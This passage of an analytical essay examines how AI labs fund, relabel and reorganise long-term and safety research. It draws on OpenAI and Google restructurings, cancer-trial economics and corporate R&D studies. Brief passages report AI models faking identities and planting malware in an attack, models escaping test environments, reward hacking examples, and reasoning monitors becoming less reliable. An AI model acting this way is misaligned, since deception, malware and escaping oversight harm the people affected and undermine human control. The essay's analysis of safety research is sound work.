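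These studies missed some safety work. Companies describe many of their tests for dangerous capabilities in the technical reports that accompany new models, and Chalkidis and Søgaard found that those reports had focused more on cyberattacks and weapons over the last two years. Strauss and colleagues left such reports out of their sample of OpenAI's and Anthropic's research, and Silva and Oduro looked only at conference papers. The small number of papers on dangerous capabilities therefore understates how much companies do about them.

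Labs already have better evidence in their own records of each team's quarterly compute allocation, headcount and stated plans. If a lab published those records for several years, outsiders could look for teams that described their work differently but kept doing the same work, and check whether their compute changed.

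## Is long-term research cut when it has nothing to do with safety?

Alignment research aims to prevent harm, sometimes embarrasses the lab and is usually far from producing revenue, so it is hard to tell which of these leads a lab to close an alignment team. Long-term research on other subjects, such as new kinds of models, doesn't involve warning about current ones. If companies cut that research too, a long timeline becomes a more plausible reason for the cuts to safety teams.

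### OpenAI's shift towards ChatGPT

In December 2025 Sam Altman declared a "code red" to improve ChatGPT, after Google's Gemini 3 had beaten OpenAI's models on independent tests. OpenAI then moved resources from experimental work to the language models behind ChatGPT, according to *OpenAI's ChatGPT push triggers senior staff exits*, a February 2026 Financial Times report in The Irish Times that drew on accounts from ten current and former employees.

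Researchers at OpenAI have to ask top executives for computing "credits" to start a project. People close to the company said that researchers who did not work on language models often had their requests refused or received too little compute to test their ideas. Receiving too little can be as bad as receiving none, because an experiment that needs 1,000 processors but gets 300 may be inconclusive, leaving the researcher with nothing to show when making the next request.

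Jerry Tworek, a vice-president of research who had led OpenAI's work on reasoning, left the company in January 2026 after seven years. He wanted to work on continual learning, which would let a model keep learning from new data without forgetting what it already knows. People close to Tworek said that OpenAI's leaders had rejected his requests for more compute and staff, leading to a stand-off with the chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

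People familiar with the dispute said Pachocki disagreed with Tworek's scientific approach and considered OpenAI's existing language-model architecture more promising. If so, Pachocki objected to the project because he thought it less likely to succeed, not because it would take longer than a product. Tworek was senior, but he still needed the agreement of someone with more power over compute, which fits the bargaining view.

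Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, rejected the report's account. He said long-term, foundational research "continues to account for the majority of our compute and investment", including hundreds of projects that researchers had started themselves. He also said OpenAI was more confident than ever in its long-term plan to build an automated researcher.

Chen and the employees could both be right. An automated researcher is a distant goal, but OpenAI is pursuing it with language models, so most of the compute could go to research that Chen calls long-term while researchers taking other approaches get almost none. One former senior employee said that people outside the main projects felt like second-class citizens. Without figures for each project, outsiders can't check Chen's claim or tell how much of this research also improves ChatGPT.

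When OpenAI was accused of abandoning long-term research, Chen described most of its work as long-term. He evidently thought this would reassure the public, recruits or investors. His response supports the view that the label improves a lab's reputation, but it provides little evidence of how the label affects a researcher's request for computing credits.

Compute remained scarce. In September 2026, OpenAI stopped accepting new customers for its $200 ChatGPT plan while it added capacity (Osmonbekov, 2026, *OpenAI has paused its $200 ChatGPT sign-ups*), even though it had expanded its compute 9.5-fold since 2023. When a company is turning away paying customers, the processors it gives to research could be earning revenue instead.

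### The products that OpenAI dropped

The teams behind OpenAI's image generator, DALL-E, and its video generator, Sora, also felt short of resources because executives considered their work less relevant to ChatGPT, according to The Irish Times. Both were products, so OpenAI does not seem to have been cutting work simply because it was long-term.

OpenAI released the Sora app in September 2025 and withdrew it on 26 April 2026. Constantin (2026) reported in *Sam Altman deleted TikTok because he could not stop scrolling* that OpenAI had decided in March to withdraw the app because it used too much compute.

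Like CriticGPT, Sora could accurately be described in two ways. It was a product for making videos, but OpenAI's *Sora 2 is here* (2025) also presented it as a step towards models that simulate the world, which the company thought would be critical for training AI to understand physical reality. The Information's *OpenAI's Plan To Revive Sora* later reported that OpenAI had nevertheless dropped both the model and the app, in a wider cull of "side projects" that used a lot of computing power. If OpenAI does revive Sora, the closure will look more like a response to a temporary shortage of computing power than a judgement against the research.

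A few weeks after the decision, Bill Peebles, who ran Sora, announced that he was leaving. Kevin Weil, who ran OpenAI for Science, announced his departure the same day, as Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI’s Former Product Chief and Sora Head Leave Company* (2026) reported. Weil's project had a longer-term goal than most of OpenAI's products, but his resignation does not show that the company cut its work on science.

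OpenAI also gave up its web browser, ChatGPT Atlas, after ten months, according to *OpenAI shuts down its Atlas browser after not even a year* (Hale, 2026). The browser was clearly not long-term research.

| Work at OpenAI | Expected payoff | Relation to ChatGPT's language models | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Improving ChatGPT | Soon | Central | Gained resources |
| Building an automated researcher | Later | Central | Remained a priority, according to Chen |
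| Tworek's continual learning | Later | A different approach | Leaders refused more resources |
| Sora | Soon as an app, later as research | Separate | OpenAI withdrew it |
| Atlas | Soon | A new way to use them | OpenAI withdrew it |
| Protecting users who become attached to ChatGPT | Now | Concerned their effects | The researcher responsible left |

In these cases, closeness to the main language models predicts the outcome better than the expected date does. March's theory allows for this, since he thought organisations neglect returns that are distant within the organisation as well as in time. But closeness doesn't explain everything. Andrea Vallone led research on how OpenAI's models should behave and was responsible for protecting the mental health of people who were becoming attached to ChatGPT. Two people familiar with her departure called this an "impossible" mission. The harm was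 current and the product was OpenAI's most important, yet Vallone left for Anthropic. The economist Tom Cunningham had left the previous year after suggesting that OpenAI was moving away from impartial research towards work that promoted the company. His complaint was about the research's independence, not its time horizon.

### Meta's research laboratory and Google DeepMind

In October 2025, Meta cut about 600 jobs from its AI division, including some at Fundamental AI Research (FAIR), its laboratory for long-range research, and others on product and infrastructure teams. It spared a new group that was building its next large models. Yann LeCun, who had founded FAIR and doubted that language models would lead to human-level intelligence, left soon afterwards to start a company based on a different approach. As at OpenAI, long-term researchers and product staff were both more likely to lose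 their jobs than the team building the main model.

Google changed who controlled its research without announcing any cuts. On 5 August 2026, Demis Hassabis stopped running Google DeepMind and became its chair and Alphabet's chief scientist. Koray Kavukcuoglu took over the unit and now reports to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai. Pichai and Hassabis told staff in *The next chapter of our AI momentum* that Kavukcuoglu would oversee the development of Gemini models, frontier AI research and the Gemini app, while Hassabis would concentrate on artificial general intelligence and science.

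The change had been coming for some time. Google had already chosen Kavukcuoglu to lead AI-powered product development (Reuters, *Google names insider Kavukcuoglu to lead AI-powered product development*, 2025), and Fortune (2026) described the new arrangement as formalising Hassabis's move away from daily management. Google was also under pressure. Gemini 3.5 Pro was reportedly months late (Axios, *Google's AI leadership shuffle*, 2026), and Google was reportedly gathering its AI leaders at its Californian headquarters to speed up work on Gemini (The Straits Times, *Google shifts AI power to California in race against Anthropic, OpenAI*, 2026).

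This could be a defeat for long-term research, because Kavukcuoglu, who now sets research priorities, also has to deliver an app. If Gemini falls further behind, he could move researchers to it without asking anyone outside his own unit. But he made his name in research and founded DeepMind's deep learning team. Hassabis could also protect long-term work in his new role as chair, if he can still win budget arguments without daily control. The staff and compute that long-term research gets over the next few years would be better evidence than the new titles.

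The reorganisation also shows that "long-term" now describes some of this work poorly. Hassabis gave up operational duties to prepare for artificial general intelligence, which he told staff he felt was "close at hand".

Investors are willing to fund ambitious research by famous people, including several senior researchers who left Google around this time. Jeff Dean, the chief scientist of Google DeepMind, and his colleague Sanjay Ghemawat set up a public benefit corporation to speed up discoveries in machine learning, science and engineering, with Google as a founding investor. David Silver, another prominent DeepMind researcher, raised $1.1 billion for a start-up.

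### Cancer drugs and the cost of waiting

We can't tell from a handful of decisions at AI labs whether projects were cut because they were long-term or because they were weak. Cancer research provides a better test because researchers can estimate how long a drug would take to develop even if no company has tried. A company usually has to show that its drug helps patients live longer. It can do this quickly when most patients die within a year or two, but the trial has to run much longer when most survive for many years.

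*Do Firms Underinvest in Long-Term Research* (Budish, Roin and Williams, 2015) gives the example of two trials of prostate cancer treatments, both published in 2011. A private company funded a three-year trial for patients whose cancer had spread, while the US National Cancer Institute funded an 18-year trial for patients with localised cancer.

Budish and colleagues matched clinical trials from 1973 to 2011 with survival records for 201 groups of patients, defined by the type of cancer and how far it had spread. A five-year survival rate 10 percentage points higher was associated with 8.7% fewer trials, and adjusting for the number of patients did not weaken the pattern.

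| How far the cancer had spread | Patients alive after five years | Trials |
|---|---|---|
| To distant parts of the body | About 10% | 11,923 |
| To nearby tissue | About 50% | 10,404 |
| Not beyond where it began | About 70% | 6,083 |

Only about 500 trials aimed to prevent cancer, compared with more than 17,000 for cancers that had come back after treatment.

Early cancers might have fewer trials because they are harder to study or because demand for new treatments is lower. To check this, the researchers looked at leukaemia and other blood cancers. Regulators often accept changes in a patient's blood as evidence that a drug for these cancers works (a "surrogate endpoint"), so companies need not wait to see how long patients live. Blood cancers with longer survival did not have fewer trials than those with shorter survival. Among cancers with short survival, where trials would have been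 quick anyway, blood cancers had about as many trials as other cancers, so it is unlikely that they attracted more research simply because they were easier to treat.

From this comparison, Budish and colleagues roughly estimated that one more year of delay reduces research by 7–23%. Some of that reduction may be sensible, since patients and governments also prefer treatments that arrive sooner, so the researchers compared public and private funding. A survival rate 10 percentage points higher was associated with 8.6% fewer publicly funded trials and about 13% fewer privately funded ones. Of the roughly 120 trials that lasted more than 20 years and had a known funder, essentially all were publicly funded.

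The funder was unknown for about half of the trials, which weakens the comparison. Part of the difference may also come from governments choosing long trials because companies were avoiding them.

Companies could avoid long trials for two reasons, and the data can't show which matters more. They may be too impatient, or they may be responding to patents, which last 20 years and usually start running before the trials are over. A simplified version of the researchers' model shows how the two combine. Suppose that a company patents a drug when the trial begins, sells it as soon as the trial ends after T years, and earns the same profit every year until the patent expires. If it values each year's profit at d times that of the year before, the drug is worth

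dᵀ + dᵀ⁺¹ + … + d¹⁹

years of profit. Setting d at 0.9 gives the following values for trials as long as the two on prostate cancer.

| What reduces the drug's value | 3-year trial | 18-year trial | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patent expiry alone | 17 | 2 | 8.5 |
| Discounting alone, with no expiry | 7.3 | 1.5 | 4.9 |
| Both | 6.1 | 0.29 | 21 |

AI companies depend much less on patents than drug companies do, so the drug industry's behaviour may exaggerate how strongly an AI lab would react to the same delay. Discounting alone is probably the closer comparison, and it still makes the slow project worth only about a fifth as much as the quick one.

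The record on cancer prevention is more directly relevant to alignment. US regulators had approved six drugs or vaccines to prevent cancer, and every one had relied on a surrogate endpoint or on publicly funded trials. Private companies paid for preventive research when they could show success early. Alignment researchers also need something they can measure now, with the added difficulty that nobody can yet check whether a good result on today's models predicts that a superhuman model will be safe.

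### Earnings targets

The study of cancer trials concerns what companies choose to start. In *The economic implications of corporate financial reporting*, Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal (2005) looked at what companies cut when money is short. They surveyed finance chiefs and other financial executives at 401 companies, asking which legal steps each executive's company might take if it was about to miss its earnings target near the end of a quarter.

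| Response | All | Technology | Other industries | Unprofitable | Profitable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cut discretionary spending, such as research, advertising or maintenance | 80% | 90% | 79% | 83% | 79% |
| Delay a new project, even at a small loss of value | 55% | 72% | 53% | 71% | 51% |

Only 8% of executives said they would change their accounting assumptions instead. One pointed out that auditors can question a company's accounting but can't easily challenge ordinary business decisions. Executives also feared for their careers. One said, "I miss the target, I'm out of a job."

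AI labs are technology companies and many lose money, so the high figures for both groups are worrying for any research that executives regard as optional. Executives' willingness to delay projects fits the earlier argument that research is easier to postpone than to reject. The pressure to cut or delay research may grow as labs go public, though executives at private companies in the survey were at least as willing to do either.

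However, the first question grouped research with advertising and maintenance, so the answers don't show whether executives would cut research in particular. The survey also did not ask whether companies would cut distant research before research that was nearly finished. The response rate was only about 10%, and Graham and colleagues acknowledge that what executives say may differ from what they do.

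Accounting rules could explain some of the cuts even if executives don't mind waiting for returns. American companies generally have to count research spending as a cost immediately, but they can spread the cost of a machine over its working life. Cancelling $10 million of research therefore adds $10 million to this year's profit before tax, while cancelling a $10 million machine that would have lasted five years adds only about $2 million. An executive trying to raise this year's profit gains as much by cancelling research that would produce returns next year as by cancelling research that would take ten years.

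### Who controls the laboratory

The source of a laboratory's funding within a company may influence how ambitious its research is. A central laboratory gets its money from headquarters, while a divisional laboratory answers to managers who run one part of the business. In *R&D, organization structure, and the development of corporate technological knowledge*, Argyres and Silverman (2004) predicted that central laboratories would produce inventions with more influence on later technology because they can coordinate work across the company more easily. They also expected central laboratories to draw on a wider range of technologies. They found support for the first prediction but more mixed evidence for the second.

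*The Organization of R&D in American Corporations*, a larger study by Arora, Belenzon and Rios, reached similar conclusions using data on 1,290 companies. It found that centralised research was more scientific, broader and more influential. Companies with decentralised research spent less on it and got fewer patents per dollar spent.

Those companies also had faster sales growth and higher market values, so an executive could reasonably conclude that moving research into the divisions is good for business even if it produces less science. But companies that were growing fast for other reasons may have preferred to decentralise. Argyres, Rios and Silverman (2019), who later studied how changes in research structure affect innovation, warned that earlier work had shown only associations at one point in time. The evidence therefore does not establish that a lab would lose its most original research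 by moving it closer to products.

How a company pays its head of research may also matter. From the late 1980s, American companies increasingly tied research leaders' pay to the performance of the whole business. *Innovation and Incentives* (Lerner and Wulf, 2007) found that among companies with centralised research, those that offered their research heads more long-term rewards, such as share options, produced more heavily cited patents. Short-term bonuses had no clear connection with innovation. Long-term rewards may have led research heads to choose better projects, or they may have attracted better research heads. In either case, commercial incentives can be compatible with ambitious research if the rewards are long-term.

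### The decline of corporate science

Companies have at times seen basic research as more than a luxury. *The Impact of Corporate Research Labs on Firms' R&D Productivity* (Knott and Vinokurova, 2021) describes how companies first set up laboratories to defend against new technologies. AT&T, for instance, feared competition from radio. Companies later used their laboratories to create new businesses as well. By 1936, American industry had about 1,150 research laboratories.

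AT&T's Bell Labs, where researchers invented the transistor in 1947, benefited from its parent's regulated monopoly on most American telephone service. AT&T could expect to still be running the network when an improvement arrived twenty years later. After the break-up of the monopoly in 1984, AT&T could no longer count on keeping as much of the benefit, even though the research took no longer than before.

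In *The Decline of Science in Corporate R&D*, Arora, Belenzon and Patacconi (2018) found that scientists at large companies in a range of industries published less between 1980 and 2006. The value that companies gained from doing science also fell, while the value of their patents held steady. Changes in publishing habits were unlikely to be the main reason for the decline. Because science remained useful for invention, Arora and colleagues concluded that companies still needed it but gained less from doing the research themselves.

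A company may leave science to universities because it can use their results for free, or because rivals will copy its own, so companies' retreat from science does not prove that they became more impatient. Levinthal and March made the same point about exploration in general.

Most of the billions that AI labs spend on research supports models they expect to sell, so this spending does not show that they have reversed the trend. A lab can also keep its training methods secret, which means research on new models can be a good private investment even when it is long-term. A method for preventing a catastrophe is harder to profit from, because much of the benefit goes to people who never pay the lab.

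### From known delays to assumed ones

The studies of drug trials, earnings targets and corporate laboratories concern real delays, financial incentives or the control of research. None of them varied what a company called its work. Budish and colleagues, for example, used patients' survival times to estimate how long a trial would last, and a drug company would have faced the same wait whatever it called the research.

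Budish and colleagues' results can still suggest how large a label's effect might be. Suppose a label affects a budget only by making managers expect a later payoff. Its effect then depends on how many years it adds to the expected wait and how much research managers cut for each extra year. If lab managers react to delay as drug companies do, the 7–23% that Budish and colleagues estimated gives a rough figure for the cut per year.

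| Years the label adds to the expected wait | Reduction in research |
|---|---|
| None | None |
| 1 | 7–23% |
| 3 | 20–54% |
| 5 | 30–73% |

The reductions for three and five years are based on the assumption that each year removes the same proportion of what is left. They are probably too high for AI labs, because drug companies react partly because of patents. They also leave out any credit or suspicion the label attracts for other reasons.

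Nobody has measured how many years the label "long-term" adds to a manager's estimate. It may add almost none for a research director like Pachocki, who knew Tworek's work well enough to dispute the science.

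## Does presenting or organising safety research as product work keep it alive?

If the label "long-term" makes managers expect a longer wait, researchers can try to change that impression in two ways. They can relabel their work, giving it a nearer purpose while leaving its content largely the same. Or they can accept being embedded in the teams that build the company's models or products, which changes their bosses, colleagues and deadlines, whatever the research is called. OpenAI's automated code review went through both changes as it developed from CriticGPT to Codex, so that case can't show which of them helped.

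### Distant worries as engineering problems

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016), by six researchers, three of them at Google Brain, tried to turn worries about advanced AI into problems that engineers could start on at once. It observed that much of the public discussion of AI accidents concerned extreme scenarios, such as a superintelligent system with a badly specified goal. It argued that these scenarios tended to make the discussion speculative and imprecise, and that people could discuss accidents productively without them. The paper's own main example was a robot that cleans offices. The last column here adds a more distant version of each of its five problems.

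| Problem | The cleaning robot | A more distant version |
|---|---|---|
| Side effects | Knocks over a vase because that is the quickest route | A powerful system harms people because its goal left them out |
| Reward hacking | Switches off its camera so that it sees no mess | A system takes control of the signal that rewards it |
| Scalable oversight | Can't ask the staff about every object before throwing it away | People can't check the work of a system more capable than they are |
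| Safe exploration | Tries putting a wet mop in an electrical socket | A system's experiment does irreversible damage |
| Change of surroundings | Uses harsh factory chemicals in an office | A system that was safe in tests fails in a situation nobody tested |

Amodei and colleagues also proposed experiments that researchers could run with the technology of the time. One was to train a speech recogniser to detect when it was likely to be wrong, for example when it heard an unfamiliar accent. They pointed out that this would have obvious practical value. They expected such work to be "robustly useful across a broad variety of potential risks", both short-term and long-term.

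The content of the research changed along with its label. Amodei and colleagues contrasted their approach with that of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that had studied some of the same problems more philosophically. If safety research became easier to fund after 2016, it could be because researchers were now running experiments rather than because they had stopped talking about superintelligence.

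The engineering version also left out some of the hardest part of the problem. Amodei and colleagues defined scalable oversight as the problem of supervising a system when people can judge its behaviour, but doing so takes too much time or money to do often. The owner of the cleaning robot in their example knows which objects are rubbish, but a person supervising a superhuman system might not know the right answer however much time they had.

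### How human feedback entered the product

Learning from human feedback is the strongest example of safety research that survived by becoming useful. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind developed a version of the method. They gave two reasons: AI systems might pursue objectives that conflict with human values, and engineers could not write down a precise goal for many useful tasks, such as scrambling an egg.

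Their system showed a person two video clips of its behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and asked which was better. A second model learned to predict these choices by giving each clip a score. If clips A and B have total scores a and b, the predicted probability that the person prefers A is

eᵃ / (eᵃ + eᵇ).

If A scores 2 and the other option scores 1, for example, the model predicts that the person will choose A about 73% of the time. The system was then trained to behave in ways that earned high predicted scores. It learned to play Atari games and move simulated robots with feedback on less than 1% of its interactions, and it learned a backflip from about an hour of a person's time. A simulated backflip had no customers, so the work was still far from a product at this stage.

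Five years later, OpenAI's Alignment team applied the method to a model the company was already selling and called the result InstructGPT. As *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes, the team hired 40 contractors and used instructions that customers had typed into a test version of the service, along with some the contractors wrote. The contractors wrote good answers for the model to imitate, then ranked several of the model's own answers. The team used these rankings much as the 2017 researchers had used choices between video clips.

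The contractors preferred the answers of a small InstructGPT model to those of GPT-3, which was more than 100 times its size. They preferred the full-sized InstructGPT model to GPT-3 about 85% of the time. On tasks such as summarising a document, InstructGPT made up information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. It also produced about 25% fewer toxic answers when told to be respectful, though it was no less biased on two standard tests.

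These results gave the company a commercial reason to keep the method, and human feedback became a standard part of training chatbots. The label probably mattered much less, since Ouyang and colleagues still called the work alignment and did not have to hide its origins to make customers want it. This is also consistent with March's argument, because the researchers no longer had to wait for a superhuman system to see whether the method worked.

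The researchers dispersed despite the method's success. By the time the InstructGPT paper appeared, Paul Christiano had moved to the Alignment Research Center and Amanda Askell to Anthropic. Jan Leike, who co-led the team, later ran the Superalignment team and resigned when it was short of compute. Sandhini Agarwal, another author, later led safety teams at OpenAI and left in July 2026, according to Axios.

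The success of human feedback didn't carry over to the harder problem either. Christiano and colleagues designed the method for tasks in which people can recognise good behaviour even if they can't demonstrate it. Superalignment was supposed to find out what to do when people can't recognise it. OpenAI could profit from human feedback for years before it had to solve that problem, so inventing the method gave the researchers little claim on compute to work on it.

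### New names for institutes and funders

Governments and donors have also relabelled safety work. Three prominent cases let us compare what an organisation did before and after its name changed.

| Old name | New name | What stayed | What changed | Money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Safety Institute | AI Security Institute (February 2025) | Testing advanced models for dangerous abilities, and research on loss of control | Bias and freedom of speech were no longer a focus; criminal misuse got its own team | £100 million at first for the taskforce that became the institute; later £66 million a year |
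| US AI Safety Institute | Center for AI Standards and Innovation (June 2025) | Voluntary testing of companies' models, including for cyber and biological risks | More emphasis on American competitiveness and on foreign AI systems | Up to $10 million from Congress in 2024, under the old name |
| Open Philanthropy's longtermist programme | Global Catastrophic Risks (2023) | Grants on advanced AI and pandemics | The name now referred to the size of the harm instead of its date | Grants for AI safety and related work rose from $168 million in 2024 to $351 million in 2025 |

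The British case comes closest to pure relabelling. Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, said the institute's work would not change. That was largely true of distant risks, but not quite true of bias, a present harm that lost its place in the institute's work. A few months after dropping "safety" from its name, the institute launched The Alignment Project to fund research on keeping advanced AI under control. The new name, which suggested a focus on espionage and crime, may have helped to protect alignment research, though a government that valued the research might have kept it going under the old name.

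In the United States, a new administration that was hostile to AI regulation renamed the institute, so any change in the institute's work could be due to the administration rather than the name. The institute also had so little money before the renaming that it could hardly have lost much.

Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, renamed its programme without abandoning the cause. Both spending figures date from after the change, so they can't show that the new name raised the budget. The donors' belief that transformative AI might be only years away better explains the growth, and would also have made "longtermist" an odd name for the programme.

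### The cost of tying alignment to products

Relabelling could damage the research even if it helps a team get money. Christiano feared that people would come to equate alignment with inoffensive chatbots. If they did, a lab that had presented alignment to its managers as product improvement would struggle to justify more alignment research once the product was polite. Christiano did not object to using alignment techniques on existing systems, and thought this could motivate alignment research and keep it grounded in experiments.

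Casper thought a backlash was more likely to come from people who worked on present harms. In his view, AI safety researchers had needlessly made enemies of this group by dismissing them, and could win allies by working with them. He also expected near-term work to produce laws and institutions as well as techniques. For example, rules that give people recourse against a discriminatory algorithm could later help regulators hold back a more dangerous system.

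One reader disagreed with Casper about allies, arguing that the people who build AI tend to see critics of bias as scolds, so researchers who worry about existential risk would have more influence if they kept their distance from those critics. If that is right, a team that swaps a long-term label for a near-term one could lose support among the engineers it wants to persuade. Neither Casper nor the reader offered data on how engineers react to the two labels. Reactions may also differ between a product manager who wants help with this month's release and a research director who finds present harms tedious or political.

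In 2026 some people in the AI safety community raised the further objection that research on existential risk can turn into product safety without anyone noticing. Researchers start from the danger of superintelligent AI and conclude that they should practise on current models. Their tests then become the ordinary checks a company needs before a release, and their work on scalable oversight becomes monitoring. They still describe the work as protection against extinction, and donors still fund it, although companies have their own reasons to do it.

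This is a problem for donors even if the work is good. Suppose a donor spends $10 million on monitoring a current model, and the company would otherwise have spent $8 million on the same thing. The donor has added only $2 million of research. Spending the $10 million on a project that no company would fund adds the full $10 million, so each dollar of monitoring research would have to be five times as valuable as a dollar of the other project to justify the grant.

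The critics also compared the researchers to people who want to prevent disasters with self-driving cars and end up making today's cars safer, which saves lives but also puts more of the cars on the road sooner. Human feedback is a good example of this, since it made language models much easier to sell. It is hard to say whether the world is safer as a result, because the alternative might have been equally powerful models that were harder to control.

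The argument is weaker on two points. Companies do not always do what they have a commercial reason to do, as the low priority of responsible AI shows. Since the attack on Hugging Face, it has also been hard to maintain the critics' view that experiments on deception in current models revealed little because those models could not keep up a plan for long. OpenAI's models faked identities and planted malware in that attack, according to The Next Web. The products had changed, so tests inspired by distant risks had become relevant to them without researchers having to relabel anything.

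### OpenAI's merger of safety and research

OpenAI reorganised its safety work in July 2026. According to Wired reporter Zeff, chief research officer Mark Chen told staff that the safety teams would now report to Mia Glaese. Glaese, who had been vice-president of research and head of alignment, became vice-president of research and safety. Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, left after the change, and Saachi Jain became interim head.

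Chen argued for the merger partly because OpenAI was training models more often and releasing them faster, which he said had created "bigger coordination challenges around safety today than ever before". He wanted safety work to have an earlier and more direct part in decisions about models, products and launches. A team that first sees a model shortly before its release can ask for a filter or a delay, but by then it can't change how the company trained the model.

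In its report on the later dispute over the Preparedness team, The Next Web also argued that a central team can end up filing warnings that nobody acts on, because its members write the assessments while other people build the models. Many security departments have moved their specialists closer to engineers for this reason.

The main objection to placing a safety team inside research is that it has less independence there. Critics cited in The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again* argued that it would have less power to delay or block a product than a team that reports directly to top leadership. A researcher may hesitate to delay a model that their own boss is responsible for finishing. Glaese's background in alignment could reduce this problem, but it would return if someone with other priorities succeeded her.

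Both sides could be right, since embedding a safety team in product work may help it find more faults but leave it with less power to get them fixed. Suppose a separate team finds 50% of a model's serious faults and persuades the company to fix 80% of those, which prevents 40% of the faults from reaching customers. An embedded team might find 80% because it sees the model earlier, but get only 50% of those fixed, which also prevents 40%. Embedding does better if it raises the share of faults found by a larger factor than it lowers the share of those fixed, but nobody has published figures for either effect.

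More frequent releases can also leave an embedded team less time for long-term research. If each release takes a researcher three weeks of testing, four releases a year leave 40 weeks for other work, and twelve leave only 16. Unless the company hires more testers, the researcher's own projects shrink without anyone deciding to cut them. A separate team can more easily protect its time by refusing requests, though doing so could make it unpopular.

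The July merger was a mild form of embedding, since the safety teams kept their own interim head. It was OpenAI's second such change in less than two years, according to The Next Web. Faster releases had since undone any improvement in coordination from the first, because Chen was now describing the problem as worse than ever. Axios reported that Wired had found the company's alignment teams in the middle of a messy reorganisation just as its models were escaping from their test environments. So even a change that eventually helps may leave a lab less prepared for a few months.

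Outside auditors could provide some of the independence that embedding takes away. In their letter *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni urged the company to keep Sam Altman's September 2026 promise to give independent evaluators ongoing access like that of employees. An auditor who works inside the company but is paid by someone else could see a model early without depending on its developers for a career. All three had worked on safety at OpenAI until the company fired them in October. They said their dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to raise concerns, and that the company might use the dispute to justify restricting auditors' access. They were defending their own conduct, so their account of the mood at OpenAI is not impartial. A separate safety team would not solve the problem they described, since its members could also lose their jobs.

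### Google's moves in both directions

In 2024 Google moved the Responsible AI teams in its research division to Google DeepMind "to be closer to where the models are built and scaled", as it announced in *Building for our AI future*. In August 2026 it decided to move DeepMind's responsibility team of about 90 people away from the model builders and into global affairs, which handles lobbying and public policy.

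DeepMind's AI responsibility team tests Google's models for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and studies chatbots' psychological effects on users. According to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in Drecksler's *Google moves DeepMind's 90-person AI responsibility team* (2026), staff told managers that moving the team to global affairs would make them less independent and give them a narrower view of what the Gemini teams were building. Some asked to join research groups that were staying in DeepMind, but managers turned them down. *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (DIGITIMES, 2026) adds that employees feared the team would find it harder to spot cybersecurity threats in new models.

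Google said bringing its responsibility teams together would help them influence safety across all its models and products. This is reasonable for a company with models in dozens of products, because a team inside DeepMind might have little contact with the people who run Search or Android. Google had also moved some responsibility teams into a central trust and safety group in 2024, so the two approaches had coexisted for a while.

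The staff's worries had a precedent in 2022, when Google moved its responsible innovation team into the compliance unit of global affairs. *Google Splits Up a Key AI Ethics Watchdog* reports that Google promised more centralised governance, while some team members feared they would protect the company more than its customers. Google later broke up that team as well.

Critics of both OpenAI and Google complained about lost independence, though the companies had moved their staff in opposite directions. The complaints are compatible if independence requires both knowing what developers are doing and being free from pressure by managers with other interests. A team inside research has that knowledge but may depend on the developers' goodwill. A team inside global affairs doesn't answer to the developers, but its new managers have to defend the company's reputation, and it may hear about problems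 late. O'Reilly and Tushman recommended separate units under shared senior management, which would try to give a team access without placing it under either research or global affairs.

Google's transfer also suggests that time horizon does not explain every reorganisation. The team it moved studied both the weapons that AI might one day help someone build and the feelings of people who use chatbots now. The move may have had more to do with control of DeepMind. Three DeepMind engineers told Fortune (2026) that Google was gradually absorbing the lab, and one described the lab's loss of its own chief executive as a "small step" in that trend.

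### Work with nothing to offer a product

Safety research can honestly be called product work only if it has a near-term use, and placing it in a product team protects it only if that team wants it. Some kinds of safety work meet both conditions, and others meet neither.

| Work | Use in a current product | Likely effect of relabelling | Likely effect of embedding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning from human feedback | Makes answers more useful | Hardly needed | Survives easily |
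| Monitoring models for signs of an attack | Protects the company and its customers | Helps, while the danger is visible | Survives, but competes with release deadlines |
| Testing for knowledge of weapons | Supports claims that a model is safe | Helps where customers or governments ask for it | Better access, but less power to object |
| Supervising answers that no person can judge | Small until products give such answers | Helps with the easier cases | Staff may drop the harder cases |
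| Designing safer alternatives to today's models | None soon | Would be misleading | Conflicts with the team's main project |
| Studying when a company should stop building | Negative | Would be misleading | Asks colleagues to give up their own work |

Published papers follow a similar pattern, with far more on human feedback than on safer designs. A lab that relied only on these two remedies would therefore keep the work it already had a reason to do, and it might appear to spend more on safety because some of that work has large budgets.

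Monitoring a model's reasoning is a difficult case. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and researchers can check it for signs that a model is planning something harmful. This is useful today, but Korbak and colleagues warned that it was becoming less reliable and wanted companies to avoid developments that would make it worse. An embedded researcher could easily get support for a better monitoring tool, but would have a much harder time persuading colleagues to reject a faster model on the grounds that nobody could read its reasoning.

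Research like this needs protection that does not depend on its usefulness to others in the lab. A lab could set aside compute that product teams can't claim, or outsiders could pay for the work. Outside funding would not always be enough, because some experiments require access to a lab's most advanced models. Relabelling this research as product work might make its position worse. If managers come to expect every safety project to improve a product, they will see projects that can't as failures, when they would have seen them as unfinished under a long-term label.

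### Telling the work apart from its name

A safety team's name, its staff and its line of research can each last without the others.

| Case | Name | Staff | Work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning from human feedback | Still in use | Several of its developers left OpenAI | Became standard in chatbots |
| UK AI Safety Institute | Changed | Largely stayed at the time of the change | Continued, with less on bias |
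| OpenAI's automated review of code | CriticGPT gave way to the Codex reviewer | At least one researcher worked on both | Continued with different methods and aims |
| Google's responsibility team | Still a responsibility team when it moved | About 90 people transferred together | Too early to tell |

Headcount is a poor measure of whether safety research continues. Suppose a team of 20 spends 70% of its time on research into supervising future systems, or 14 person-years a year. After the team is embedded in product groups, 18 people remain but spend only 20% of their time on that research, or 3.6 person-years. The company could truthfully say it had kept 90% of the staff, although the time spent on the research had fallen by about three-quarters.

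A better test would have the team write down, before the reorganisation, the questions it was trying to answer and what would count as progress on each. A year later, independent researchers would read the team's papers and internal reports, with names and dates removed, and judge whether the work still addressed those questions. They would also need records of how the team spent its time and compute, since a team can keep mentioning a question in its papers after it has stopped working on it.

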